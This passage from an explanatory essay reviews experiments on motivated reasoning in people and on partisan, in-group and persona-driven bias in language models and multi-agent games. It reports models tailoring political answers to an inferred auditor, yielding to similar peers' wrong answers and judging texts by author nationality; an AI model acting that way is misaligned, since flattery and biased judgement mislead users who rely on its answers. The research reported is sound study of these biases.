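| 10 cents | False | 25.9 | 16.6 |
| $1.50 | True | 30.1 | 25.7 |
| $1.50 | False | 31.2 | 22.3 |

Payment reduced the bias by about 34% in the first experiment and 22% in the second, although the stakes in the second were 15 times higher. The two experiments recruited people from different websites, so the comparison isn't exact. But the remaining bias in the second experiment cost participants $7.20 on average, more than half of the bonus they could have earned.

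Stein and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 592 people, to test whether participants had been unsure and used their politics to break ties. Calling a message false never gained or lost them money. In one version, they gained 50 cents for correctly calling a message true and lost $1.50 for doing so wrongly, so they could expect to gain from calling a message true only if they were more than 75% sure of it. These payments removed only 39% of the bias on true messages and 44% on false ones. Many participants seem to have been quite confident in their mistakes.

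Stein and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining bias is sincere, but that leaves open where the beliefs came from. The differential-knowledge account is one possible explanation, since participants had never seen the messages before but had spent years reading different things about related subjects.

Alternatively, people may have had a partisan motive that was stronger than the payment. This is hard to believe if they knew their answers were false, because a wrong answer in the second experiment left them $3 worse off than a right one, and their friends would never hear about it. It's more plausible if the motive is unconscious, as Williams suggests. If loyalty has made a claim seem obviously true to someone, she will think she is earning the money by endorsing it. So sincere belief doesn't rule out a group motive, and payment is a poor way to detect a motive that people don't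 know they have.

### Rewarding loyalty

Paying people for accuracy gives them a new reason to be right without removing any reason to agree with their party. A more direct test of a group motive is to make the group matter more to people and see whether their conclusions move towards the group's. Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook did something like this in a 2014 experiment on support for an energy law. Asking people to justify their party affiliation moved their opinions towards the party's position, while asking them to be accurate left their opinions close to those of the control group.

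People learn nothing about energy by explaining why they are Democrats, so differences in knowledge can't easily account for this result. But explaining it does bring the party to mind, which may make them more inclined to use its judgement as a shortcut. Prior and colleagues found hints of a similar effect when they added President Bush's name to their factual questions. Bias rose slightly and the effect of the accuracy incentives fell by about half, although both changes could have been due to chance.

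In their second experiment, Rathje and colleagues asked 998 people to judge whether headlines were accurate and divided them into four groups. One group received no bonus. Another could earn up to $1 for judging accuracy correctly, a third could earn the same amount for identifying the articles that members of their own party would like on social media, and a fourth could earn both bonuses.

Rathje and colleagues scored accuracy by subtracting the number of false headlines a person accepted from the number of true ones they accepted. The average was 2.02 with no bonus, 3.01 with the accuracy bonus, 1.78 with the party bonus and 2.42 with both. They conclude that social goals interfere with accuracy. The clearest evidence is that people scored lower with both bonuses than with the accuracy bonus alone. The difference between the party bonus and no bonus could be due to chance.

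The party bonus, which paid people to think about what their party likes, also had almost no effect on partisan bias in which headlines they believed. People accepted 1.72 more headlines that suited their side than headlines that didn't without a bonus, and 1.76 more with the party bonus. The party bonus did make them more willing to share stories that suited their side, whether true or false.

This counts somewhat against the idea that people adjust their beliefs to whatever their group rewards. But the test was weak, because researchers rewarded participants for predicting other people's tastes, and doing that well wouldn't earn them approval from their own party.

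### When the incentive has gone

A person's friends might punish her for giving an answer they dislike, but they don't see what she enters in an online survey. Most of these experiments therefore lacked the usual social penalties from the start, and participants were still biased. Some of the bias may come from habit or from the private pleasure of supporting one's side. Some may also be left over from incentives people faced years earlier.

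Suppose Kahan's accountant and a colleague in another town both start with odds of 0.5 to 1, or 33%, that humans are warming the planet. Three independent studies then appear, each with results three times as likely if humans are responsible as if they aren't. The colleague accepts all three and multiplies his odds by 3 × 3 × 3, reaching 13.5 to 1, or 93%. The accountant, afraid of losing her friends, finds reasons to dismiss all three and stays at 33%.

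She then moves to a city where nobody minds what she thinks about the climate. When a fourth study comes out, as strong as the others, she judges it fairly. Her estimate rises to 60%, and her colleague's rises to 98%. If a survey paid them both for honest answers, those answers would still be far apart, even though neither is now reasoning with a motive. More evidence would gradually bring their estimates together, but only if she came across it.

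Offering her money today can only show whether she will give a different answer now, not whether her friends once influenced her. Experiments with newly invented teams, such as Team Spain, can't measure the lasting effects of such influence either, because the teams have no past.

The accountant's doubts can also spread to people who never knew her friends. Suppose she wrote a column about climate science for the local paper before she moved. It gives her conclusion and arguments but doesn't mention the dinner invitations she was afraid of losing. Decades later, a reader in another country could come to share her view with nothing to gain from it, and a language model trained on the column could learn to produce the same arguments.

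## Do language models reason like partisans, with or without an assigned identity?

The simplest way to test whether a language model reasons like a partisan is to give it an experiment that people have already taken. Pate and colleagues gave finished assistants with no persona the texts and questions from four American experiments from 2013 to 2016, which had 8,558 participants in total. One was the 2014 energy-law experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook. Druckman worked on three of the four original experiments and is also one of Pate's co-authors.

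In all four experiments, people reported how strongly they supported a policy or technology. The researchers varied what people read beforehand, using some cues to encourage a directional goal and others an accuracy goal.

| Topic | Directional cues | Accuracy cues | How people responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | Having to justify one's party affiliation | Having to justify one's opinion | The directional cue moved them towards their party; the accuracy cue made no difference |
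| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicised claims that cast doubt on the science | Warnings, corrections and requests for accuracy | Politicised claims lowered support; the accuracy cues raised it again |
| Oil drilling, and the DREAM Act on young immigrants | News that the parties were polarised on the issue | News that they weren't | They followed their party, and rated its arguments as stronger, only when the parties were polarised |
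| Tax cuts and an education bill | Polarised parties and high personal stakes | Neither of these | Party endorsements, polarisation and personal stakes all played a part |

The experiments had 73 conditions in total, each a different combination of information and cues. Pate and colleagues aimed for 44 to 58 answers per condition from each model, for a total of 3,574 answers per model. They tested ten models, two each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. One model in each pair was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

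They compared models with people using *Kendall's tau*, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered. Take any two conditions. If people and the model both showed more support in the same one, the pair is concordant, and if they disagreed about which was higher, it's discordant. When there are no ties,

*tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs*

A tau of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship.

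No model's results had a strong positive correlation with people's in any experiment. The models' average correlations ranged from −0.08 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.42 for Mistral 8x7B, though Mistral's came from the energy-law experiment alone. Only three individual correlations were both positive and statistically significant. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law.

For two of the experiments, Pate and colleagues also checked whether each condition moved models in the same direction as people, classifying each effect as a rise, a fall or no clear change. Models matched people in 36% to 71% of conditions on the energy law, and in 17% to 54% on oil drilling and the DREAM Act. Picking one of the three outcomes at random would match people about a third of the time.

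In two experiments, people and models rated the arguments on each side. People's ratings were closely tied to their opinions, with a tau of 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. For models, tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. People who rationalise tend to favour arguments for what they have already concluded, and these models did less of that. But people who change their minds in response to good arguments would also show a close tie, so the looser tie doesn't show that the models reason better than people. Most of the models also failed to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

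Asking models to explain themselves before answering strengthened the link between ratings and opinions, but it didn't make their responses to the cues more like people's.

### What the weak correlations leave open

Pate and colleagues conclude that models without a persona don't appear to reproduce human motivated reasoning. The results support a narrower conclusion, partly because only 22 of the 40 possible correlations (ten models in four experiments) are available. The researchers dropped a model from an analysis if it failed to give more than 10% of the expected answers in any condition, and they dropped Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four experiments.

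The refusals also depended on the cues. In the energy-law experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when prompted to justify its party affiliation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku mostly failed when the prompt contained neither kind of cue. Six models often gave no answer in the control conditions of the experiment on drilling and the DREAM Act. Some refusals came with the explanation that an AI model has no opinions on such issues. The remaining correlations therefore describe the models that most readily gave political opinions, and we can't tell how the others would have answered.

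A model without a persona also has no party, so it's unclear how it should interpret an instruction to justify its party affiliation. Where the original researchers had reported results by party, Pate and colleagues compared models with Democrats, because most models lean left. That is reasonable, but leaning left isn't the same as belonging to the Democratic Party. The lean is also unstable. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on questions that divide the parties. By default, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions, but this fell to between 14% and 43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican.

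A weak correlation also doesn't rule out a large partisan bias. Here are some invented averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, for Democrats and for a model that favours Democrats.

| Who endorses the bill | Democrats' support | Model's support |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans only | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Nobody | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Both parties | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Democrats only | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Of the six possible pairs of conditions, three are concordant and three are discordant, so tau is 0. But when the endorsement switches from Republicans to Democrats, the model's support rises by 2 points and the Democrats' own support by only 1.5, so the model is more partisan than the people. It differs from them in how it reacts when nobody endorses the bill or when everybody does. A researcher looking for a congruence effect would have to compare the two partisan conditions directly, regardless of the results in the other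 two.

Each correlation is based on only a dozen or two conditions, so a moderate one can easily be due to chance. Getting 44 answers from one model is also more like asking one person 44 times than asking 44 people. None of the ten models was its developer's most capable, and most are now out of date. Pate and colleagues also point out that the original experiments were published between 2013 and 2016, so the policies may have been in the models' training data.

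The experiment counts against the idea that a model trained on human writing will automatically respond to a party cue as a partisan would. Such a model might still judge a message by who sent it.

### Changing the author and nothing else

Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich (UZH) tested this by keeping texts the same and changing their supposed authors, in a study published in *Science Advances* in November 2025. According to UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, they had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral) write statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccine mandates and climate policy. The same models then made 192,000 judgements of the statements, sometimes with no information about the author and sometimes with a false label attributing a statement to a person of a certain nationality or to another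 AI model.

The four models' judgements of the texts matched more than 90% of the time when the prompt named no author. All four, including the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed much less with the same texts when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". The DeepSeek model's agreement fell by as much as 75% on geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Most of the models also agreed slightly less with texts attributed to another AI.

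Judging the same words differently depending on the author's nationality is biased output, but it doesn't look like loyalty. DeepSeek's model wasn't kinder to Chinese authors, as we would expect if it sided with its makers' country. Nor did AI models prefer texts by other AIs, as they should have if they sided with their own kind. They more likely learned the bias from a great deal of writing that is wary of Chinese sources and of machine-written text.

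The label might also have acted as information. UZH attributes the fall on Taiwan to DeepSeek's model expecting a Chinese person to hold a different view. A mismatch between a text and its supposed author might justify doubting that this person wrote it, but the author's nationality doesn't weaken an argument that is fully set out in the text.

Spitale concludes from the 90% agreement that there is no "war of ideologies" between the models. That seems fair, but agreement doesn't show that the models are unbiased, since they could have learned the same biases from similar training data.

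Source preferences also affect which news a chatbot passes on. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) used real news articles from 2024 with left or right labels and found that models consistently tended to cite left-leaning sources. A model can therefore favour one side's sources in everyday use without being assigned a side.

### "We are" and "They are"

Earlier researchers looked for group bias in how models complete sentences. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models each produce 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Software classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Some models, such as GPT-2, were only pretrained, and others, such as GPT-4, were also post-trained.

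In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are". For example, if a third of the "They are" sentences were positive, about half of the "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". When Hu and colleagues ran the same analysis on human-written text from large pretraining datasets, the differences were 68% and 69%, respectively. The bias was generally weaker in models trained to follow instructions.

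These results are easy to overinterpret, because the "we" in these sentences doesn't refer to a group the model belongs to. When a pretrained-only model continues "We are", it writes what a person who began a sentence that way might write, and that person is often advertising something. For example, one version of GPT-2 produced "We are a group of talented young people", which sounds like a company's website. The test also gave the models no evidence to judge, so it can't show whether they engage in motivated reasoning.

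Comparing models before and after extra training can help trace bias to its source. Hu and colleagues gave several small models extra training on Twitter posts by American Republicans or Democrats. Before this training, the models' odds of writing a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and their odds of writing a negative one were 82% higher after "They are" than after "We are". Afterward, the figures were 361% and 550%. A version of GPT-2 trained on Republican posts wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

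The researchers then repeated the training with GPT-2, removing some of the posts' positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences. Removing half of them made little difference. Removing all of both kinds brought the bias down to about the level of the original GPT-2, or lower. So the bias depended on the text, as we'd expect if models were imitating their training text. GPT-2 favored either party depending on which party's tweets it was trained on. It's hard to imagine a lifelong Democrat becoming a Republican after reading a batch of Republican tweets.

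Hu and colleagues also searched two large collections of real conversations between people and chatbots, including more than half a million with ChatGPT, and found the same pattern in both the people's and the models' writing. But these models are old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and today's assistants rarely continue an unfinished sentence. More recent experiments usually assign the model an identity.

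### Answering in character

An assigned identity can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to that identity. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told four models to adopt each of 19 identities and answer 24 sets of test questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law and ethics. Four of the identities were political: a lifelong Democrat, a lifelong Republican, a supporter of Barack Obama and a supporter of Donald Trump.

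The researchers focused on a version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. For 80% of the identities, it did significantly worse on at least one set of questions than when it answered as "a human". As "a religious person", it scored more than 35% lower overall and 69% lower in college chemistry. It did better on ethics questions as an Obama supporter than as a Trump supporter. GPT-4 Turbo, the least affected of the four models, still did worse on some questions with 42% of the identities.

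In chemistry, the model seems to have been acting out a stereotype of how religious people think. Motivated reasoning can't explain its scores, because religious people don't risk their standing in their group by balancing equations correctly, and the group gains nothing when they get them wrong. GPT-3.5 rejected stereotypes of this kind when researchers asked about them directly. For example, it said physical disability made no difference to mathematical ability. But it did worse at mathematics when it played a physically disabled person, and sometimes claimed that its disability prevented it from answering.

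Political personas may work the same way. If a model does badly on ethics questions when playing a Trump supporter, it may be imitating one unflatteringly. The partisan users in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* also polarised to different degrees depending on the topic and the persuasion technique. This could be because models have learned that partisans care more about some issues than others, or because they imitate partisans in more detail on some subjects. Neither explanation requires the model to have a motive to help the persona's party.

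### A peer who resembles you

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of role-play when a model has to decide whom to believe. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B personas from a large collection of invented Americans. Another model wrote six variations on each persona, ranging from almost the same to unrelated. In one example, the model plays a 35-year-old software engineer, the similar peer is a 34-year-old data scientist, and the dissimilar peer is a 28-year-old artist.

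The model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then read that each peer favoured a different answer, and it chose again. To measure favouritism, Lei and colleagues took questions that the model had first answered correctly and gave both peers wrong answers. They then subtracted how often the model adopted the dissimilar peer's answer from how often it adopted the similar peer's. They call the result the *tribe coefficient*:

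*tribe coefficient = adoption of the similar peer's wrong answer − adoption of the dissimilar peer's wrong answer*

In other trials, one peer was right. The table gives results from MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of academic knowledge. The first two columns of figures are in percentage points. The last two show how often the model answered correctly when the peers differed most in how similar they were to its persona.

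| Model | Tribe coefficient, smallest difference between peers | Tribe coefficient, largest difference between peers | Correct when the similar peer was right | Correct when the dissimilar peer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 20.8 | 87.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 20.3 | 86.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 35.5 | 86.1% | 49.8% |

When both peers were wrong and the difference between them was greatest, GPT-4o ended up with the right answer 52.8% of the time. This rose by about 5 points when the dissimilar peer gave the right answer and by 34 points when the similar peer did. Similar peers had more influence than dissimilar ones even when outnumbered three to one.

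When models heard from only one peer, similarity mattered much less. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer from a similar peer 38.3% of the time and from a dissimilar one 30.8% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5% and 72.6%, so it usually gave in to either kind of peer. Much of the apparent group loyalty here is a general readiness to give in, and similarity mainly determines which peer a model follows when two disagree.

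Lei and colleagues conclude that identity causes the favouritism, because it nearly disappeared when they hid the descriptions of the peers. But the descriptions also reveal what the peers know. In the example with the software engineer, the data scientist has "expertise in machine learning", while the artist prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a mathematics question, anyone might sensibly listen to the data scientist. Hiding the descriptions removes clues about both expertise and identity, so this test can't separate their effects.

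Using a wide range of personas should reduce this problem, since an artist's similar peer would probably be another artist. But some of the problem may remain. A better experiment would give both peers the same qualifications and vary only something irrelevant to the question, such as their home town or favourite sport.

Lei and colleagues also found more favouritism in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.70 between its accuracy and its tribe coefficient across 57 subjects. That fits the idea that a model relies on the peers' descriptions when it's unsure of the answer. The researchers argue that favouritism isn't a rational response to uncertainty, because it also appeared in questions with no definite right answer. But a model would be most uncertain about those questions, so the objection isn't very convincing.

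The models also weren't told that they belonged to a group. Lei and colleagues drew on the minimal-group experiments but replaced arbitrary labels with resemblance. Two data scientists who have never met may think alike without feeling loyal to each other, so these results are weaker evidence of group feeling in models than the Team Spain experiments are of group feeling in people.

### More conformist than people, but less clannish

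Comparing models with particular people better shows how human this behaviour is. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which people rated how far they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel. They then saw other people's ratings, could change their own, and chose whom to follow in later rounds. The researchers gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of these participants, and put each of these "digital twins" through the same steps.

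The twins imitated people poorly. Across the 12 models, the highest correlation between the twins' first ratings and those of the people they imitated was 0.31. The twins were also generally easier to sway than people. Proma and colleagues measured how closely changes in belief followed the gap between a participant's first rating and the average rating of others. The correlation was about 0.32 in people. It was higher in 11 of the 12 models, with a statistically significant difference in eight, and reached 0.55 in one small Llama model.

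If a wish to belong caused this, we might expect the twins to follow like-minded people. The human participants followed others whose ratings differed from their own by an average of 0.95 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Of the nine models that could complete this step, seven chose people whose ratings differed from theirs by more than that, typically by 1.0 to 1.3 points. The other two chose people with slightly closer ratings. Most of the models therefore moved more than the human participants did toward the opinions of whoever happened to be around, but chose people who agreed with them less closely.

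This seems to conflict with the results from Lei and colleagues, whose models strongly favoured peers like themselves. But those peers had descriptions, while the digital twins were shown only other people's ratings and reasons. Models may respond to a description that matches their own without being drawn to people who share their opinions. In human politics the two usually go together, since a conservative's friends are often both similar to her and in agreement with her. Neither experiment used the largest commercial models of 2026. The digital twins also kept no memory between rounds, so they couldn't form an attachment to the people they followed.

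### Playing a partisan and having a partisan's incentives

Pate and colleagues cite two studies, by Saloni Dash and colleagues and by Eunjung Cho and colleagues, in which models with assigned personalities or roles seemed to pursue different motivations. Pate and colleagues also tried personas, repeating the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes with models given identities that matched the original sample in age, race, education, income, party, ideology and several other respects. The personas changed the models' answers, but the models still didn't respond to motivational cues as people did. Every correlation between the models' pattern across conditions and people's was below 0.24, and none was statistically significant.

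Pate and colleagues take this to suggest that motivational cues don't affect models even when they have personas. But this experiment was the least suited of their four to testing party loyalty. Its directional cue was a politicised claim that the science was uncertain, whereas the other three used the parties themselves. A model playing a Republican was given no new information about what Republicans thought of nanotubes, so it had no party line to follow. The researchers had practical reasons for choosing this experiment, including that its original authors had published the make-up of their sample, but they didn't test how a Republican persona would respond to learning that Republicans had endorsed an energy law.

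The conflict between the two sets of results is therefore smaller than it looks, because they measure different things:

*persona effect = answer as a Republican − answer as a Democrat, with the same incentives*

*incentive effect = answer when loyalty pays − answer when it doesn't, with the same persona*

American campaigns often prepare for a debate by having an aide play the opponent. A Democratic aide playing the Republican candidate will attack her own party's energy policy, so the assigned persona has a large effect on what she says. Suppose Republican voters suddenly become more favorable to wind farms. The real candidate has a reason to soften his position, because he could lose votes. The aide doesn't have that reason, so she'll change her performance only if she hears the news and knows how a candidate like him would react.

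To tell the two effects apart, a researcher has to vary both the persona and the incentive in the same experiment. In a hypothetical experiment, two models rate the quality of a study that supports a gun ban on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model plays a Democrat in some trials and a Republican in others, and the prompt says the rating is either private or visible to the persona's friends.

| Model | Setting | As a Democrat | As a Republican | Gap |
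|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Private | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A | Friends can see | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | Private | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| B | Friends can see | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Model A is equally partisan in both settings. Model B is just as partisan on average, but it is more partisan when its persona has more to lose, as the theory of identity-protective cognition predicts. B needn't have a motive of its own to do this, since it could be imitating how people in its training text behave around their friends.

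Most of the persona experiments so far can't distinguish A from B, because they changed who the model was playing without changing what that character had to gain or lose. A model may also play A's fixed part because it poorly understands how belonging affects people. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested models from seven families on 600 questions about human motivation, set in 200 invented situations. The models had particular difficulty with motives of "love & belonging", and tended to expect people to be more rational and idealistic than they are. A model that expects a Republican to weigh evidence calmly in front of his friends won't convincingly play one who is afraid of losing them.

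Telling a model that its friends are watching is also a weak incentive, because the model loses nothing by ignoring it. Repeated games between teams provide a stronger incentive, because each choice wins or loses points and the other players can respond to it in the next round.

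## Why do language-model agents favour their own team?

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour their own side. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, 64 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 took a test of visual judgement, and the researchers pretended to sort them into groups by their scores. Each boy then divided points between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and got none himself. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, the boys were essentially fair when both recipients came from the same group, but favoured their own group when the recipients came from different ones. Tajfel, Billig and Bundy found that the boys mainly tried to make the gap between the groups as large as possible, even if their own group got fewer points as a result. Later experiments with random teams, such as Team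 Spain and Team Greece, build on this idea.

Researchers now run similar games with *agents*, copies of a language model that each make their own choices. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) put 20 agents at a time into two groups called Kappa and Tilon. Over 500 turns, agents chose whether to compliment, criticise, gossip with or cooperate with a random partner, and each choice raised or lowered the trust between them. Agents running on each of six models came to trust their own group more when they could see group labels, by 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1, but showed no bias when the labels were hidden. However, agents who could see the labels also saw their trust scores from earlier turns, so the bias could have come from the labels or from a growing record of friendly interactions between teammates.

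### Ten rounds, then a fresh decision

Chen designed an experiment to separate the two. Eight agents, known only as A1 to A8, belong to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent sees a log, called its *history*, of what it gave, what it received and which group everyone belongs to.

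Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points, with no memory of its previous decisions in the series. Some prompts include the history and some don't, and some show the group labels and some don't. Chen compares decisions that differ in only one of these respects:

*favouritism = points to own group's candidate − points to other group's candidate*

*cue effect = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither*

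*history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history*

The cue effect measures what a label does by itself, and the history effect measures what the agent's record of past play adds.

Chen also ran two versions of the task. In one, the agent has to give away all ten points, like Tajfel's boys. In the other, it can keep as many as it likes, so every point it gives away leaves it with one fewer. The results for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, differed considerably between the two versions.

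| Version of the task | Cue effect | History effect | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can't keep points | 6.23 | 0.42 | 6.65 |
| Agent can keep points | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.61 |

In the costless version, nearly all the favouritism seems to come from the label. When giving has a cost, the history contributes about twice as much as the label. Total favouritism falls by only about a point.

The pattern was similar in most of the 15 OpenAI models that Chen tested. Twelve had a cue effect above 3 points when agents could not keep points, and in all twelve it shrank when they could, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. When agents could keep points, 11 of the 15 models had a history effect of roughly 3.5 to 8 points. The history effect grew as agents played more rounds, until it levelled off. It also carried over to strangers. For example, GPT-4.1 mini's history raised its favouritism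 towards a newcomer with its own group's label by 3.49 points.

Chen concludes that the large label effects in earlier studies mostly come from using a task in which the agent loses nothing by favouring its own team. The task's wording also matters. Deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way cut the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side from over half to a quarter. A model that has nothing to gain or lose, and has been told only that it is Blue, may treat the label as a hint about the purpose of the game.

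But some of the change occurred because agents had fewer points to give. When Chen added the option to keep points, agents without a history kept about four and had only six left to give. If an agent kept four points and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, a cue effect of 6.23 would fall to about 3.7. The actual effect in that test was about 2.6, so the option to keep points did weaken the label's influence, but by less than the full drop from 6.23 to 2.6.

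The history effect has a similar problem, because agents were much more generous when they had a history. Suppose an agent without a history keeps six points, gives three to a teammate and one to a rival. With a history, it keeps nothing and gives 7.5 to the teammate and 2.5 to the rival. Its favouritism, measured as the gap between the two amounts, rises from 2 points to 5, but the teammate still gets three-quarters of what it gives away. The history effect therefore combines stronger favouritism with greater generosity to everyone.

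### Rewriting the past

Generosity can't explain the results of Chen's scripted histories. In these, each group favours itself (*polarised*), everyone splits the points equally (*even-handed*), or the agent's own group favours the other side (*reversed*). A fourth script is polarised overall, but the teammate the agent will later judge has given it only 0 to 2 points out of 10 each time, while the rival has given it 8 to 10. The table shows favouritism in points, and negative numbers mean the agent favoured the rival. The prompts didn't show the candidates' group labels, but agents could recognise the candidates by name.

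| Model | Polarised | Even-handed | Reversed | Stingy teammate, generous rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

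After an even-handed history, none of the 15 OpenAI models favoured its own group by more than 1.6 points. After the reversed history, all of them favoured the other group, most by about as much as they had favoured their own after the polarised history. This suggests that the models copy the pattern in the history rather than act from loyalty to a group. It is also evidence against the idea that they have read about Tajfel's experiments and are reproducing his results, because the boys in those experiments never favoured the other group.

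Agents might also have been repaying kindness, since their teammates were usually the ones who had been generous to them in the polarised script. Past generosity clearly affects how much the more capable models give. When a teammate had been stingy and a rival generous, 11 of the OpenAI models gave more to the rival, while the four smallest still favoured the teammate. But 13 of the 15 models still favoured their own group, by 4.5 to 8.2 points, in another script where agents saw only their own past choices and so had no kindness to repay. They seem to have continued a pattern, which language models learn to do in pretraining.

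Chen describes the general pattern as conformity to observed behaviour. Group labels extend this pattern to strangers, but an individual's record can override it if the model is capable enough to keep track of individuals.

Agents with a history still favoured teammates when the prompt didn't show labels. To find out why, Chen gave the same two candidates new names, so that agents could no longer match them to the log. Favouritism then fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. When the labels were visible, new names made little or no difference. Without labels, agents had evidently relied on remembering that A3, for example, was on their team.

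Chen's result rules out a bias that works without any information about who belongs to which group. It doesn't rule out loyalty, because even a devoted football fan will treat two strangers alike if he can't tell which one supports his club. Lee also found no favouritism when agents couldn't see labels, so the two agree more than Chen suggests by presenting the result as a correction to earlier work, including Lee's.

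### Models that don't take sides

GPT-6 Astra also favoured its own group after a polarised script, by 5.61 points. In the unscripted experiments it had split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies, and its cue and history effects were both close to zero. It had seemed fair because every copy opened with an even split, which gave each copy an even-handed history to follow. When Astra saw only its own part of a polarised history, its favouritism was 0.23 points, compared with 4.96 when it saw only what others had done. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way.

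Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to fit into Chen's account. It also split points evenly by default, and it copied its group when the group favoured the other side. But after watching both groups favour themselves for ten rounds, it favoured its own by only 0.83 points. Copying alone can't explain this difference. Chen suggests that Opus has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, which would mean that at least one model brings a disposition of its own to the game.

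### Betrayal, shame and a price for leaving

Chen also wrote continuations of the games to see how agents would react to events that test people's loyalty. In one, two members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds while the others go along with them. A questionnaire measured how strongly the agent identified with each group. On all 15 OpenAI models, agents went from identifying strongly with their own group to identifying more with the other one. When they could give up 3 of their 10 points to leave, 92% to 100% did so on 14 of the models. In a comparison without the targeting, no agents gave up points to leave on 13 models.

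Some agents then received an apology from the culprits, some got their points back, and some saw the rest of the group publicly reprimand the culprits. The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its group by 2.3 points when nobody had done anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand.

This looks much like hurt feelings. Chen argues that conformity explains it better, because a reprimand shows the agent what its group approves of. But the result fits both explanations, since someone who badly wanted to belong would also be most relieved to hear the rest of the group take their side. The payments to leave don't distinguish between the explanations either, because anyone has good reason to leave a group that mistreats them.

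The conformity account has more trouble explaining shame. After a teammate was caught cheating, agents on all 15 models reported less pride in their group, and on 14 of the models at least 96% of agents gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheat. They hadn't seen anyone else do this, so they can't have been copying their group. They may have been imitating their training text, in which respectable characters tend to distance themselves from cheats. Among the three Claude models, Haiku 4.5 always gave up the point, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the time, and Opus 5.5 never did.

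But agents did take the group's view into account. When the group made excuses for the cheater, the share of agents who paid to disavow the cheater fell to 44% on GPT-4.1 and 8% on o3. The scandal barely changed how agents divided points between uninvolved members of the two groups.

The best evidence against attachment comes from agents that changed teams. In continuations where an agent had joined a different group, it divided points between two strangers, one with its old group's label and one with its new group's. Agents favoured the new label on 14 of the 15 models, by 9.8 points on Terra. Agents on Terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 still said 79% to 89% of the time that they preferred their old group. Agents lose nothing by stating a loyalty in a questionnaire, so how they divide points is probably a better guide.

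Few agents chose to leave their group. Chen made 2,304 free offers to change groups, in games where some groups were visibly richer than others. No agents accepted on eight models, and at most 10% did on six others. In about 90% of their explanations, agents mentioned that teammates had returned their support. When the richest other group invited them, most agents accepted on some of the weaker models, including every copy of GPT-4o mini, but at most 3% did on six of the stronger ones. Refusing to move resembles loyalty, but it could equally reflect a preference for agents with a good record.

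One of Chen's predictions failed. If agents copy what they see their group do, seeing a teammate win a prize and share it should make them more generous to the whole group, but it had almost no effect on how they treated other teammates. Chen suggests that agents learn a norm from repeated behaviour, and that a single act only affects the reputation of whoever did it. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that the history effect grows with more rounds, but Chen added it after seeing the result.

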